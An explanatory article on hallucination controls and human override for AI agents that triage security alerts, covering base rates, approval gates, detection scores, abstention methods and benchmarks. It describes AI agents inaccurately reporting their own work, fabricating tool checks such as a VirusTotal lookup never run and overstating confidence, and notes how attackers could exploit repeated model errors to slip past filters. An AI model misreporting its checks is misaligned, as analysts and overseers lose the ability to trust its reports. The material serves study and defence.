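# Hallucination controls and human override for AI in critical security decisions

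## How AI is used in security decisions and how it errs

Hallucination controls are techniques that prevent or detect AI outputs unsupported by evidence. Human override means that a person refuses, changes, halts or reverses an automated decision. Both apply in computer security, where organisations now let AI systems sort alerts about possible attacks, report software flaws and sometimes take defensive action themselves, such as cutting a server off from the network. Most of these systems use large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. An *agent* is a language model that an operator has given tools for tasks such as searching logs or disabling an account.

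A *hallucination* is an output that a model presents as fact or as a sound action without support from any evidence available to it. In security, a hallucination can end the investigation of a real break-in or take a healthy server offline, and organisations often rely on a person to catch it first.

### One alert, from detection to recovery

Much of this happens in a *security operations center* (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois. Their paper, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, reconstructs one attack there almost minute by minute.

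At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to a database server through an account with no password, and two minutes later downloaded three files onto it. The server then contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. The break-in had raised no *alert*, an automatic notice that activity fits a suspicious pattern, but the burst of connections matched a rule about scanning, so the SOC's network monitor raised one.

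An analyst who takes up such an alert searches the logs around it to see whether the server has behaved this way before, who logged in and what it downloaded. The logs are kept in a SIEM (security information and event management system), a searchable store of records from across the network. The analyst then makes the first decision on the alert, known as *triage*, and either dismisses it or escalates it for deeper investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dismissed alert may get no further review, so a real attack behind it can continue.

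In Illinois, no one acted on the alert right away. By 07:11 the attack had set off about 1,100 alerts, and an analyst recognised the attack and blocked all traffic to and from the server. This is *containment*, an action that limits an attack, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account. An hour later, outside services confirmed that one of the files was malicious, and that evening the security operations centre (SOC) blocked external access to the same database software on certain other servers. Investigators did not have a snapshot of the server to examine until 23 December. NIST, the US standards agency, sorts this work into three phases: detect, respond and recover.

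People did most, but not all, of this by hand. A router that blocks addresses matching high-confidence patterns had stopped the attacker's scan of the internal network. It handled 44.9% of the alerts without an analyst from December 2020 to July 2022. The router follows fixed rules, while a language model can be used for the steps where somebody has to read, search and judge.

In security work, AI models sometimes advise an analyst and sometimes make the decision themselves. Elastic, which sells software for security operations centers (SOCs), has an agent that writes detection rules, hunts through a machine's logs, triages the alert and opens a case. Microsoft has built an autonomous triage agent into Defender, its security product. According to Microsoft's marketplace listing, the agent sorts alerts into malicious ones and false alarms and resolves them itself, with written reasons. In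 July 2026, the security firm Blackpoint Cyber was selling an agent that contains high-confidence attacks on user accounts on its own, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes a model trained to read an incident's logs and propose the whole sequence of recovery steps.

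### Four errors, and one that is not a hallucination

The simplest error is an invented fact. Security teams refer to known software flaws by CVE identifiers, which are catalogue numbers from a public list. A language model can produce a number in the right format, with a plausible description and severity rating, for a flaw that does not exist. Analysts can easily check for this error by looking up the number. In *Hallucinations at the Firewall*, a research plan rather than a finished study, Woo (2026) lists fabricated CVEs and fictional attack paths among the hallucinations to investigate. Woo expects them to lead analysts to install the wrong patches or lose time on nonexistent threats.

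In a *fabricated check*, the model reports the result of a search or test that it never ran. This is harder to spot because the false part of the output is the claim that a check was done. In Elastic's example, a model asked about a suspicious file may write that VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, found it clean, without having contacted VirusTotal. Elastic tests for this with the fingerprint of a harmless file that antivirus engines flag by design, so the right answer never changes, and it records every tool call. In one correct run, the record shows the lookup and its result, with 65 engines reporting the file as malicious. If the record shows no lookup, the verdict is unsupported. Elastic is testing its own platform, but the method would work on others.

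An *unsupported verdict* is a conclusion that does not follow from the results of searches the AI actually ran. Tsegai and colleagues describe an employee's mail account with seven successful logins in three minutes, all from one address inside the company. An agent proposed to treat this as an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95, because the logins came too close together for a person typing. That inference about the timing is reasonable, but the logs showed no failed logins or outside addresses, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting leaves the same trace. A second agent, which saw the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, raised this objection, and a third reversed the verdict. The error is more dangerous when an agent closes an alert as harmless because its search for related activity found no records, since an empty result shows only that this particular search found nothing.

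The last kind is a proposed action that does nothing or does harm. Hammar and colleagues give the do-nothing case an exact definition. They describe the state of an incident by six yes-or-no entries:

- containment (the attack has stopped spreading)
- assessment (its scope is known)
- preservation (the evidence is safe)
- eviction (the attacker is out)
- hardening (the same attack would fail next time)
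- restoration (services are running again)

Write $J(s)$ for the expected number of further steps from state $s$ until all six entries are yes. A response action $a$ is hallucinated if it leaves that number where it was:

$$J(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\left[J(s_{t+1}) \mid a, s_t\right] = 0$$

In one of their test incidents, a server is infected with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that an attacker can demand payment. The correct plan starts by unplugging the server and blocking the outside address that controls the malware. If a model instead recommends blocking an address the malware never contacts, that action changes none of the six entries. The definition covers this useless action but not harmful ones. The correct plan copies the server's disk in step three and wipes it in step four. Swapping those steps permanently destroys the evidence, which makes the expected time to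 full recovery longer rather than equal, so the equation does not hold. For anyone deciding whether to let an agent act, harmful actions surely belong in the same category as useless ones, and this broader sense is the one that matters for override.

All of these differ from an ordinary wrong guess on adequate evidence. Suppose an agent checks a login, finds the right password, the usual laptop and a valid second factor, and closes the alert, but the attacker was sitting at the laptop. The verdict was wrong, but the evidence supported it. Some attacks look just like routine work in the logs. Of the 225 attack alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used, three came from log lines that differed from lines of harmless activity only in the time stamp and a process number. Requiring every claim to rest on a real search would not prevent such mistakes.

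A model that calls a file malicious without looking it up may be right by luck, and a test that counts only correct answers will give it full marks. Elastic caps such an answer at 6 points out of 10, which seems sensible because the same habit will produce a wrong answer on some other file.

### What makes a decision critical

How critical a security decision is depends on how much harm it would do if wrong, how hard it is to undo, and how much time there is to make it.

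How drastic a security action looks does not always match how hard it is to undo. Blocking the Illinois server by mistake would have cut off researchers' access for a while, but an analyst could have lifted the block. Wiping its disk would have been permanent. Dismissing the alert can be the hardest choice to undo, even though it looks the mildest because nothing visible happens, since nobody would know there was a case to revisit.

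The need for speed favours automation. Hammar and colleagues note that a delay of a few minutes can let ransomware encrypt systems or spread across the network. In Illinois, three hours and 27 minutes passed between the first alert and the block. In that time the server made 1,069 login attempts against outside web servers and more than 5,000 connections to guess passwords. An agent that isolated the machine at 03:44 would have prevented nearly all of this activity. Decisions are difficult when minutes count and the action is also costly or permanent, such as shutting down a payment system on suspicion of ransomware.

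### Why a system that is 99% right is mostly wrong when it raises a flag

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from attacks. An AI system gives the right answer on 99% of the attacks and on 99% of the harmless events. It flags about 10 of the 10 attacks (9.9 on average). It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless events, which is about 100. So of roughly 110 flags a day, 10 are real:

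$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.99}{0.001 \times 0.99 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09$$

About 9% of the flags are real. If the system contained everything it flagged, it would make about 100 wrong containments a day.

The *base rate*, the share of all events that are attacks, is so low that even a small error rate on harmless events produces more false alarms than real ones. Axelsson made this argument about attack detectors in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion can raise a false alarm on no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions would still have 58% of its alarms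 be real. Reducing false alarms therefore improves the share of real alarms much more than catching more attacks does.

Real base rates can be lower than in the example. Yang and colleagues linked 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts to successful attacks, or about one in 13,000. At that rate, fewer than 1% of the alerts flagged by a 99% accurate system would be real attacks.

The result is less serious than it looks, for two reasons. First, one attack can set off many alerts (the 2021 break-in produced 1,101, apparently almost all of those 1,114), so a system that misses some can still catch the attack from others. Second, the alerts counted as "harmless" include some from real attackers. At least 27% of the alerts in Illinois came from attackers who failed to get in, and blocking them is only a minor mistake. Another 49% were *benign triggers*, where the rule fired correctly on activity that had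 a legitimate explanation. Wrong containments do the most harm in these cases because they interrupt somebody's work.

Because attacks are rare, a system can also be right about nearly all the alerts it dismisses and still miss many attacks. In the example, the system dismisses about 9,890 alerts a day and misses an attack roughly once every ten days, so nearly all its dismissals are correct. But a system that dismissed every alert would also be right 99.9% of the time, while missing every attack. A better measure is therefore the *false-negative rate*, the share of real attacks that a system dismisses, which is 1% for the first system and 100% for the second.

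### Where a person can stand

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, set out five levels of AI autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, and match them to roles for the analyst. For the question of who can stop an error, it is enough to ask when the person comes in:

- Approval before. The action waits at an *approval gate* until a person allows it.
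- Veto during. The action will go ahead by default, but a person has a *veto window* in which to stop it.
- Review after. The system acts at once, and a person checks later and reverses what was wrong, if that is still possible.

Suppose that at 03:44 an agent in Illinois recommends blocking the server. If the block needs approval, it waits until somebody reads the request, which might well have been at 07:11 again. Yang and colleagues found that more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. With a ten-minute veto window, the block happens at 03:54 unless somebody objects, and perhaps nobody is watching at that hour. With review afterwards, the block happens immediately and an analyst looks at it in the morning. The designer must also decide what happens when no answer comes.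 A *fail-safe* is a design that falls back to the less harmful state when the AI, the connection or the human reviewer fails, but during a suspected attack it may be far from obvious whether that state is "connected" or "disconnected".

Approval takes labour as well as time. In the base-rate example, approving every containment means about 110 decisions a day, which a team can probably manage, but approving every dismissal means reading 9,890 alerts, which is the job the system was supposed to take over. Hammar and colleagues reject having an operator judge whether each proposed action is hallucinated, because it defeats the purpose of using the model, yet they conclude that in most cases a person should validate the model's actions before execution.

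A human reviewer at one of these places may also miss errors. Reviewers may follow a recommendation despite contrary evidence or overlook what the system did not flag (*automation bias*), and they may become less attentive as requests accumulate (*approval fatigue*).

The damage depends on how far technical controls can reduce the errors and how many of the remaining errors a person stops. If better controls cut the 100 wrong containments a day to 20, and reviewers stop half of those, ten still go through. If reviewers grow less watchful because errors have become rare, and stop only one in ten, 18 go through.

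## Scores that signal a hallucination, and what can be proved from them

A system can reduce the errors that reach a reviewer by scoring each output for how likely it is to be a hallucination and holding back the doubtful ones. This works only if a guess differs measurably from an answer the model has grounds for. How often the two differ depends partly on why models guess.

### Why models guess

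Developers first train a language model to predict the text of a very large collection of documents (*pretraining*), then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions (*post-training*). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both stages push models towards guessing.

They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model that has not seen the date often enough can only produce a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues relate such errors to the easier task of sorting valid statements from false ones:

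$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements misclassified when the model's own probabilities are used to sort an equal mix of valid and false statements. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. Pretraining tends to close this gap. For birthdays, the fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is tiny because each right date has 364 wrong ones. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

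CVE numbers seem to be the same kind of fact, because you can't work out the flaw from the number. A model is even more likely to get an organisation's own machine names and accounts wrong, because most of them never appear in public text. But it can learn regular patterns such as grammar without this kind of error, according to the later version of the argument (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*).

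Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine grade this way. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

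$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.9$ a mistake costs nine points, and at $t = 0.75$ it costs three (the paper prints two, evidently a slip). A SOC could choose its own target. If one missed attack does as much harm as 99 correct dismissals do good, the system should dismiss an alert only when it is more than 99% likely to be right.

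Sources differ on whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. These claims seem compatible, since a model that says "I don't know" fails to match the truth but asserts nothing false. The practical difficulty is knowing when a model should abstain.

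### Disagreement between repeated answers

The three birthdays suggest a test. A model that has learned a fact will usually repeat it, while its guesses vary, so one can ask the same question several times and look for contradictions. A complication is that the same answer can come in different words. *Semantic entropy* deals with this by counting meanings. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the score is

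$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose an agent is asked ten times which machine an attacker reached first. If six answers name the mail server, three name the database and one names a laptop, the score is about 0.90. If all ten name the mail server, the score is 0.

The method also works on a single claim inside a longer report. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes 25 more samples, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy across the three groups.

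Researchers usually measure such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.82 to 0.92 for semantic entropy on errors that varied between samples. Semantic entropy did much worse in more recent tests on all errors together. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested detectors at the bank BNY on seven sets of questions, and the standard version of semantic entropy scored only 0.48 to 0.62 on GPT-5.4. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy, 0.579 for simpler checks of agreement between samples, and 0.825 for a detector that combines 31 measurements.

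The main problem is that models often repeat the same mistake. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, all ten samples had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the questions. The entropy is then zero, just as it is when a model consistently gives the correct answer. The 99% came from financial texts full of similar names and nearby figures, where the models gave the same wrong name or figure each time. Security logs may well produce the same effect because they contain long lists of nearly identical machine names and addresses.

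Tan and colleagues call a wrong answer *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that trend holds, semantic entropy will become less useful as models improve, because it will miss a growing share of their errors. Pawar and colleagues' poor results on a much newer model fit this trend, though the two groups used mostly different questions.

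### Probabilities, probes and stated confidence

Three other signals do not depend on the answers disagreeing. One is the probability that the model assigns to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. A model may produce the same date every time and still have given the final digit a low probability. Pawar and colleagues' score combines how evenly the model spread its probability over alternative tokens with how much its confidence varied between samples. The score achieved 0.56 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4, even though it could use only the second measurement because OpenAI's interface returned just one candidate per token.

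Even so, when all samples agreed on a wrong answer, between 21% and 56% of these errors looked more certain than a typical correct answer. A classifier trained on both token probabilities and semantic entropy did best overall, leading or tying in 11 of 26 combinations of model and question set. It needs labelled examples from the task, which for a SOC means alerts where someone has already checked the AI's answers.

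A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and predicts whether the answer is right. The cheapest signal is *stated confidence*, where one simply asks the model how sure it is. Tan and colleagues tested a version of this in which the model judges whether its own answer is true, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "True". Their AUROC results cover four models and two sets of questions:

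| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on this model and a second one | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Probes clearly do best on repeated errors, but these figures come from probes trained and tested on the same kind of question. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on science questions and tested it on trivia, or the reverse, it scored only 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated errors. A SOC that bought a ready-made probe would probably get scores closer to that range.

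The second model helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B repeated a wrong answer every time on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did so. Companies that sell access to their models generally hide the activations, but customers can still feed an answer to an open model and probe that model instead. In one test, a probe on Llama3.1-70B alone detected the repeated errors of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B slightly better (0.87) than a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself (0.83).

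Analysts are most likely to see a model's stated confidence, and they should treat it with caution. The agent that mistook a mail program's logins for an attack reported a confidence of 0.95. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their preferences rewards a model for sounding sure. It adds that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. OpenAI charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. A model's activations may still be more informative than its words. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that activations can signal whether an answer is correct even when the output is overconfident.

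All these tests used questions with known answers. When a model proposes an action, such as disconnecting a server, several choices may be good, and candidates can differ without contradicting one another.

### Choosing an action by simulating the recovery

The incident-response method of Hammar and colleagues compares actions by their predicted consequences. It uses DeepSeek-R1-14B, which is small enough for an organisation to run on its own hardware. The team fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 68,000 examples of incidents with suitable responses. They built 500 of these from attacks on a 64-machine test network and generated the rest with two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

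During an incident, software extracts identifiers such as CVE numbers from the logs and looks them up in outside databases. The lookup matters for flaws discovered after the model's training. It lets a model that has never encountered CVE-2021-44228 recommend measures specific to that flaw, instead of only recommending that the machine be isolated.

The model then proposes $N$ candidate actions (three in the experiments). For each one, it simulates the rest of the recovery three times, predicting the state after every step until the system is fully restored. The program picks the candidate with the shortest average recovery time. By the earlier definition, an action is hallucinated if it leaves the expected remaining recovery time $J$ unchanged, so an accurate simulation should show it as a wasted step.

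The same model both proposes the actions and predicts what they will do, and it may be wrong about both. Hammar and colleagues prove that, given enough simulations, the program picks a useful action whenever at least one candidate is useful and

$$\delta > 2\eta\,\lVert J\rVert_\infty\left(\lVert \tilde J\rVert_\infty + 1\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest reduction in recovery time from any useful action, and is unrelated to the $\delta$ above. $\lVert J\rVert_\infty$ is the longest expected recovery time from any state, and $\lVert \tilde J\rVert_\infty$ is the longest the model predicts. The model's error, $\eta$, is the largest total difference, for any one state and action, between the predicted and real probabilities of what happens next. It ranges from 0 to 2.

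This condition is very demanding. Suppose every useful action saves at least one step and no recovery takes more than six, in reality or in the simulation. Then $\eta$ must be below $1/(2 \times 6 \times 7)$, or about 0.012, which means the model can put at most about 0.6% of the probability on the wrong outcomes, for every action in every state. With recoveries of 13 steps, roughly the average in the experiments, the limit falls to just over 0.1%. No current model is likely to predict the course of a cyberattack that well. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may still work in practice when the condition is not met.

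Hammar and colleagues tested the method on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, plus five false alarms. They measured recovery time in actions rather than minutes, and counted an action with superfluous steps as two.

| | Recovery time | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method | 13.46 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
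| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 12.3% | 4.2% |

The headline figure of "up to 22%" shorter recovery comes from the comparison with o3. The method's recovery is 17% shorter than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and its rate of failed recoveries is almost the same. All three models in the comparison date from 2025, so the test is little evidence of how the method would compare with today's models.

Removing one part at a time shows what each contributes. Average recovery time rose to 25.68 without fine-tuning, to 20.87 without simulation, and only to 14.68 without the lookups. Before fine-tuning, the model usually chose the right type of action (a score of 0.93 out of 1), but its action matched the reference answer only 16% of the time. Afterwards the figures were 0.97 and 89%. Hammar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to write actions in the style of the training data. Some of the measured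 improvement may reflect wording. The simulation result is stronger evidence, and it suggests that checking predicted consequences helps.

### Why more candidates may not help

The filter can do nothing if all the candidates are hallucinated. To limit that risk, Hammar and colleagues estimate how often the model hallucinates. They check $L$ sample actions and find a share $\bar h$ of them hallucinated. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, limits the chance that the true rate $h$ is much higher:

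$$P(h \geq \bar h + \epsilon) \leq e^{-2\epsilon^2 L}$$

The paper used 30 samples and a 99% confidence level, which makes the margin $\epsilon$ about 0.28. If 6 of the 30 actions were hallucinated, the true rate could be as high as about 48%. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points would take about 920 checked actions.

They then put the probability that all $N$ candidates are hallucinated at $h^N$. With $h = 0.2$ and three candidates this is 0.8%, and adding candidates can make it arbitrarily small. But $h$ is an average over incidents, and the calculation is valid only if the model is equally likely to fail on each of them. If the model instead always fails on 20% of incidents and never on the rest, the average is still 20%, but all three candidates fail together in 20% of cases rather than 0.8%, and adding candidates does not lower that figure.

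Reality is probably somewhere in between. If the model hallucinates 70% of the time on a hard fifth of incidents and 7.5% of the time on the others, the average is again 20%. Three candidates all fail in about 6.9% of cases, more than eight times the estimate. In general, if $h(I)$ is the hallucination rate on incident $I$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(I)^N\right] \geq \left(\mathbb{E}\left[h(I)\right]\right)^N$$

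and the two sides are equal only if every incident is equally hard (or $N$ is 1). The power is correct for a single incident with its own rate, but a defender facing a new attack does not know that rate.

Hammar and colleagues compared their bound with measured hallucination rates for up to four candidates, and it held. But the bound includes the wide margin of 0.28, so it could easily hold even if failures cluster. With a measured rate of 20%, the bound on the chance that all three candidates fail is 11%, well above the 6.9% in the mixed example.

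### Refusing to act when predictions disagree

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), a later paper by the same team, gives the system a way to decline. It also widens the definition of a hallucinated action to any action that fails to reduce the expected remaining time. The definition now includes harmful actions, such as shutting down a machine unrelated to the attack.

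As before, the model proposes $N$ actions and predicts the time $T_i$ needed to finish the job after each. The *consistency* of the set depends on how widely these predictions vary:

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{b}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(T_i - \bar T\right)^2\right)$$

where $\bar T$ is the average prediction and $b$ sets how quickly disagreement lowers the score. The sum divided by $N$ is the variance. Take $b = 1$. Predictions of 4, 4 and 5 steps have a variance of about 0.22 and a consistency of about 0.80. Predictions of 2, 6 and 10 have a variance of about 10.7, and the consistency is practically zero. If $\lambda$ is above a threshold, the system recommends the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains.

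Consistency here means that the model predicts similar remaining times for the candidate actions, even if the actions themselves differ. Isolating a server, blocking an address and changing a firewall rule count as perfectly consistent if the model predicts the same remaining time for all three. One excellent action alongside two useless ones lowers the score, even though the system would have picked the excellent one.

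When the system abstains, it gets feedback on the action it would have chosen, either from an expert or by safely testing the action on a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the network. It adds the feedback to the model's instructions and generates new candidates. The paper proves that this loop eventually produces a consistent set. However, the proof assumes that the model already picks each action with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence, that the action is the best one, and a model that could do this would have little need for a hallucination filter.

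In the experiments on the same 25 incidents, abstention reduced the average hallucination probability from 0.06 to 0.02. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. Average recovery time fell to 12.02 actions. The feedback was a written explanation of why the action would or would not work, a considerable advantage that the rival models apparently lacked.

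The threshold was also strict. With $b = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.9, three predictions pass only if their variance is at most about 0.12. Whole-number predictions must all be identical, because even 4, 4 and 5 score only 0.82. The paper gives 10, 12 and 11 steps as an example of good agreement, but these score 0.55, so the system would abstain.

### What the 5% limit covers

Hammar and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal abstention*, which ranks a new case among past cases whose outcome is known. One collects $n$ sets of candidates for which the system's choice was hallucinated, computes their consistency scores and sorts them. To let through at most a share $\kappa$ of hallucinated cases, the threshold is the score at position

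$$k = \left\lceil (n+1)(1-\kappa) \right\rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past cases and a limit of 5%, $k$ is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

If a new hallucinated case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions before, between and after the 99 sorted scores. It passes only if it lands above the 95th score, which is true of five positions, so its chance of passing is 5%. This proof doesn't assume that the consistency score is good, and it would work for any other score. With 99 cases, the lowest limit it can support is 1%, so a lower limit would need more cases.

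Collecting those cases takes work, because reviewers have to find 99 hallucinations. Hammar and colleagues collected 100 by prompting the model with example incidents and checking its actions by hand. If 20% of a system's choices are hallucinated, reviewers must check about 500 choices to find 99 hallucinations. At 6%, the rate without abstention in the experiments, they must check about 1,650.

The limit applies to the share of hallucinated cases that pass. An operator would rather know the share of passed recommendations that are hallucinated, which can be quite different. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, of which 200 are hallucinated. At the 5% limit, 10 of these pass. If 60% of the 800 good cases also pass, the operator sees 490 recommendations, about 2% of them hallucinated. If only 10% of the good cases pass, the operator sees 90 recommendations, about 11% of them hallucinated. The guarantee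 is the same in both situations. A poor score meets the limit by holding back nearly all cases, here 910 of the 1,000, and passing those to people has its own drawbacks.

Anyone who buys a system with a "5% hallucination limit" should also ask how many good actions it lets through and how often the model hallucinates in the first place.

### Repeated errors and adapting attackers

If all three candidates recommend patching a flaw that does not exist, and the model predicts four remaining steps after each, the variance is zero and the consistency is 1, the highest possible score. The system therefore cannot distinguish this case from one where the model is right.

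The 5% limit still holds despite such errors, but they can stop the system from ever acting. If 10 of the 99 past cases have a consistency of exactly 1, the 95th smallest score is also 1, and no new case can score higher. A semantic-entropy filter would have had the same problem on every set of questions that Pawar and colleagues used. At least 39% of the hallucinated answers in each set had an entropy of zero, so a threshold strict enough to stop 95% of hallucinated answers would also have stopped every correct one.

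Hammar and colleagues got better results with their own score. Their threshold of 0.9 implies that at most four of their 100 hallucinated cases scored above it, so this model rarely made consistent mistakes on these incidents. Larger models might make them more often, given Tan and colleagues' findings.

Repeated errors seem especially likely in security because every sample relies on the same evidence. If a search covers the wrong dates and finds nothing, the model may conclude ten times out of ten that the machine is clean. Asking again does not help, and in alert triage neither does having the model review its own verdict. It helps to add information from outside the model, such as a new search, a test in a digital twin or the record of tool calls that Elastic uses to catch fabricated checks.

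The guarantee also assumes that old and new cases are all independent draws from the same distribution. That may be reasonable for equipment faults, but attackers choose what they do. The 5% of hallucinated cases that pass might all involve one trick, in which malware takes the name of a backup program and the model calls it harmless every time. An attacker who discovered this would use the trick in every attack, and nearly all of those attacks would pass. The 5% figure would still be correct for the old mix of cases, but the new cases would no longer match that mix. Attackers can also influence what the model reads, because user names and file names they choose end up in the logs. They could even make the logs so confusing that the system abstains while the attack continues.

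Harmless changes can also invalidate the threshold. Pawar and colleagues found that the best detector depended on both the model and the questions, so a SOC that switches models should recalibrate. Regular recalibration also helps against attackers, but only partly, because it needs examples of hallucinations that somebody has found, and people are least likely to have checked the ones that passed the filter.

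## Benchmark tests of AI triage of security alerts

How much a filter has to catch depends on how often the model guesses, and current models differ widely in this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis puts 3,000 factual questions to each model and computes a *hallucination rate*, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

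The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November 2026 was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest reasoning effort. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, 4%.

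A model can answer most questions correctly and still give wrong answers to many of the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly (79%), and its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67. That implies it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, is therefore roughly 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The rates also change quickly. In September, on an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

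None of these benchmarks measures triage. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model can recall without documents or tools, whereas a triage agent can search the logs, which contain most of what it needs to know. A model that guesses at historical dates may therefore behave well with a search tool, and one that admits it doesn't know them may still close an alert because a search found nothing. Artificial Analysis (2026) also publishes a Cyber Index, but it tests how well agents find and fix software flaws.

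### Five ways to investigate an alert

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test triage itself. They replayed a public recording of four days of activity on a test network into Wazuh, a working SIEM, whose rules raised alerts much as they would in a company. In the recording, an attacker searches a web server for hidden directories, scans its WordPress software for known weaknesses, scans other services and gains administrator rights on a machine. The test uses a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

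An agent receives only one alert and must choose what else to look for before escalating or dismissing it. It can look up related alerts, search for an address or user name, count alerts over a period, and look for unusual patterns.

Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising such an investigation, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides.
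- ReAct makes up to five, choosing each one after seeing the last result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own verdict and may change it.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, writes checking questions for itself, answers them and may change its verdict.

The table includes AIDA, the remedy that the team designed afterwards. Some of the counts follow from the published rates.

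| Method | Attack alerts dismissed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
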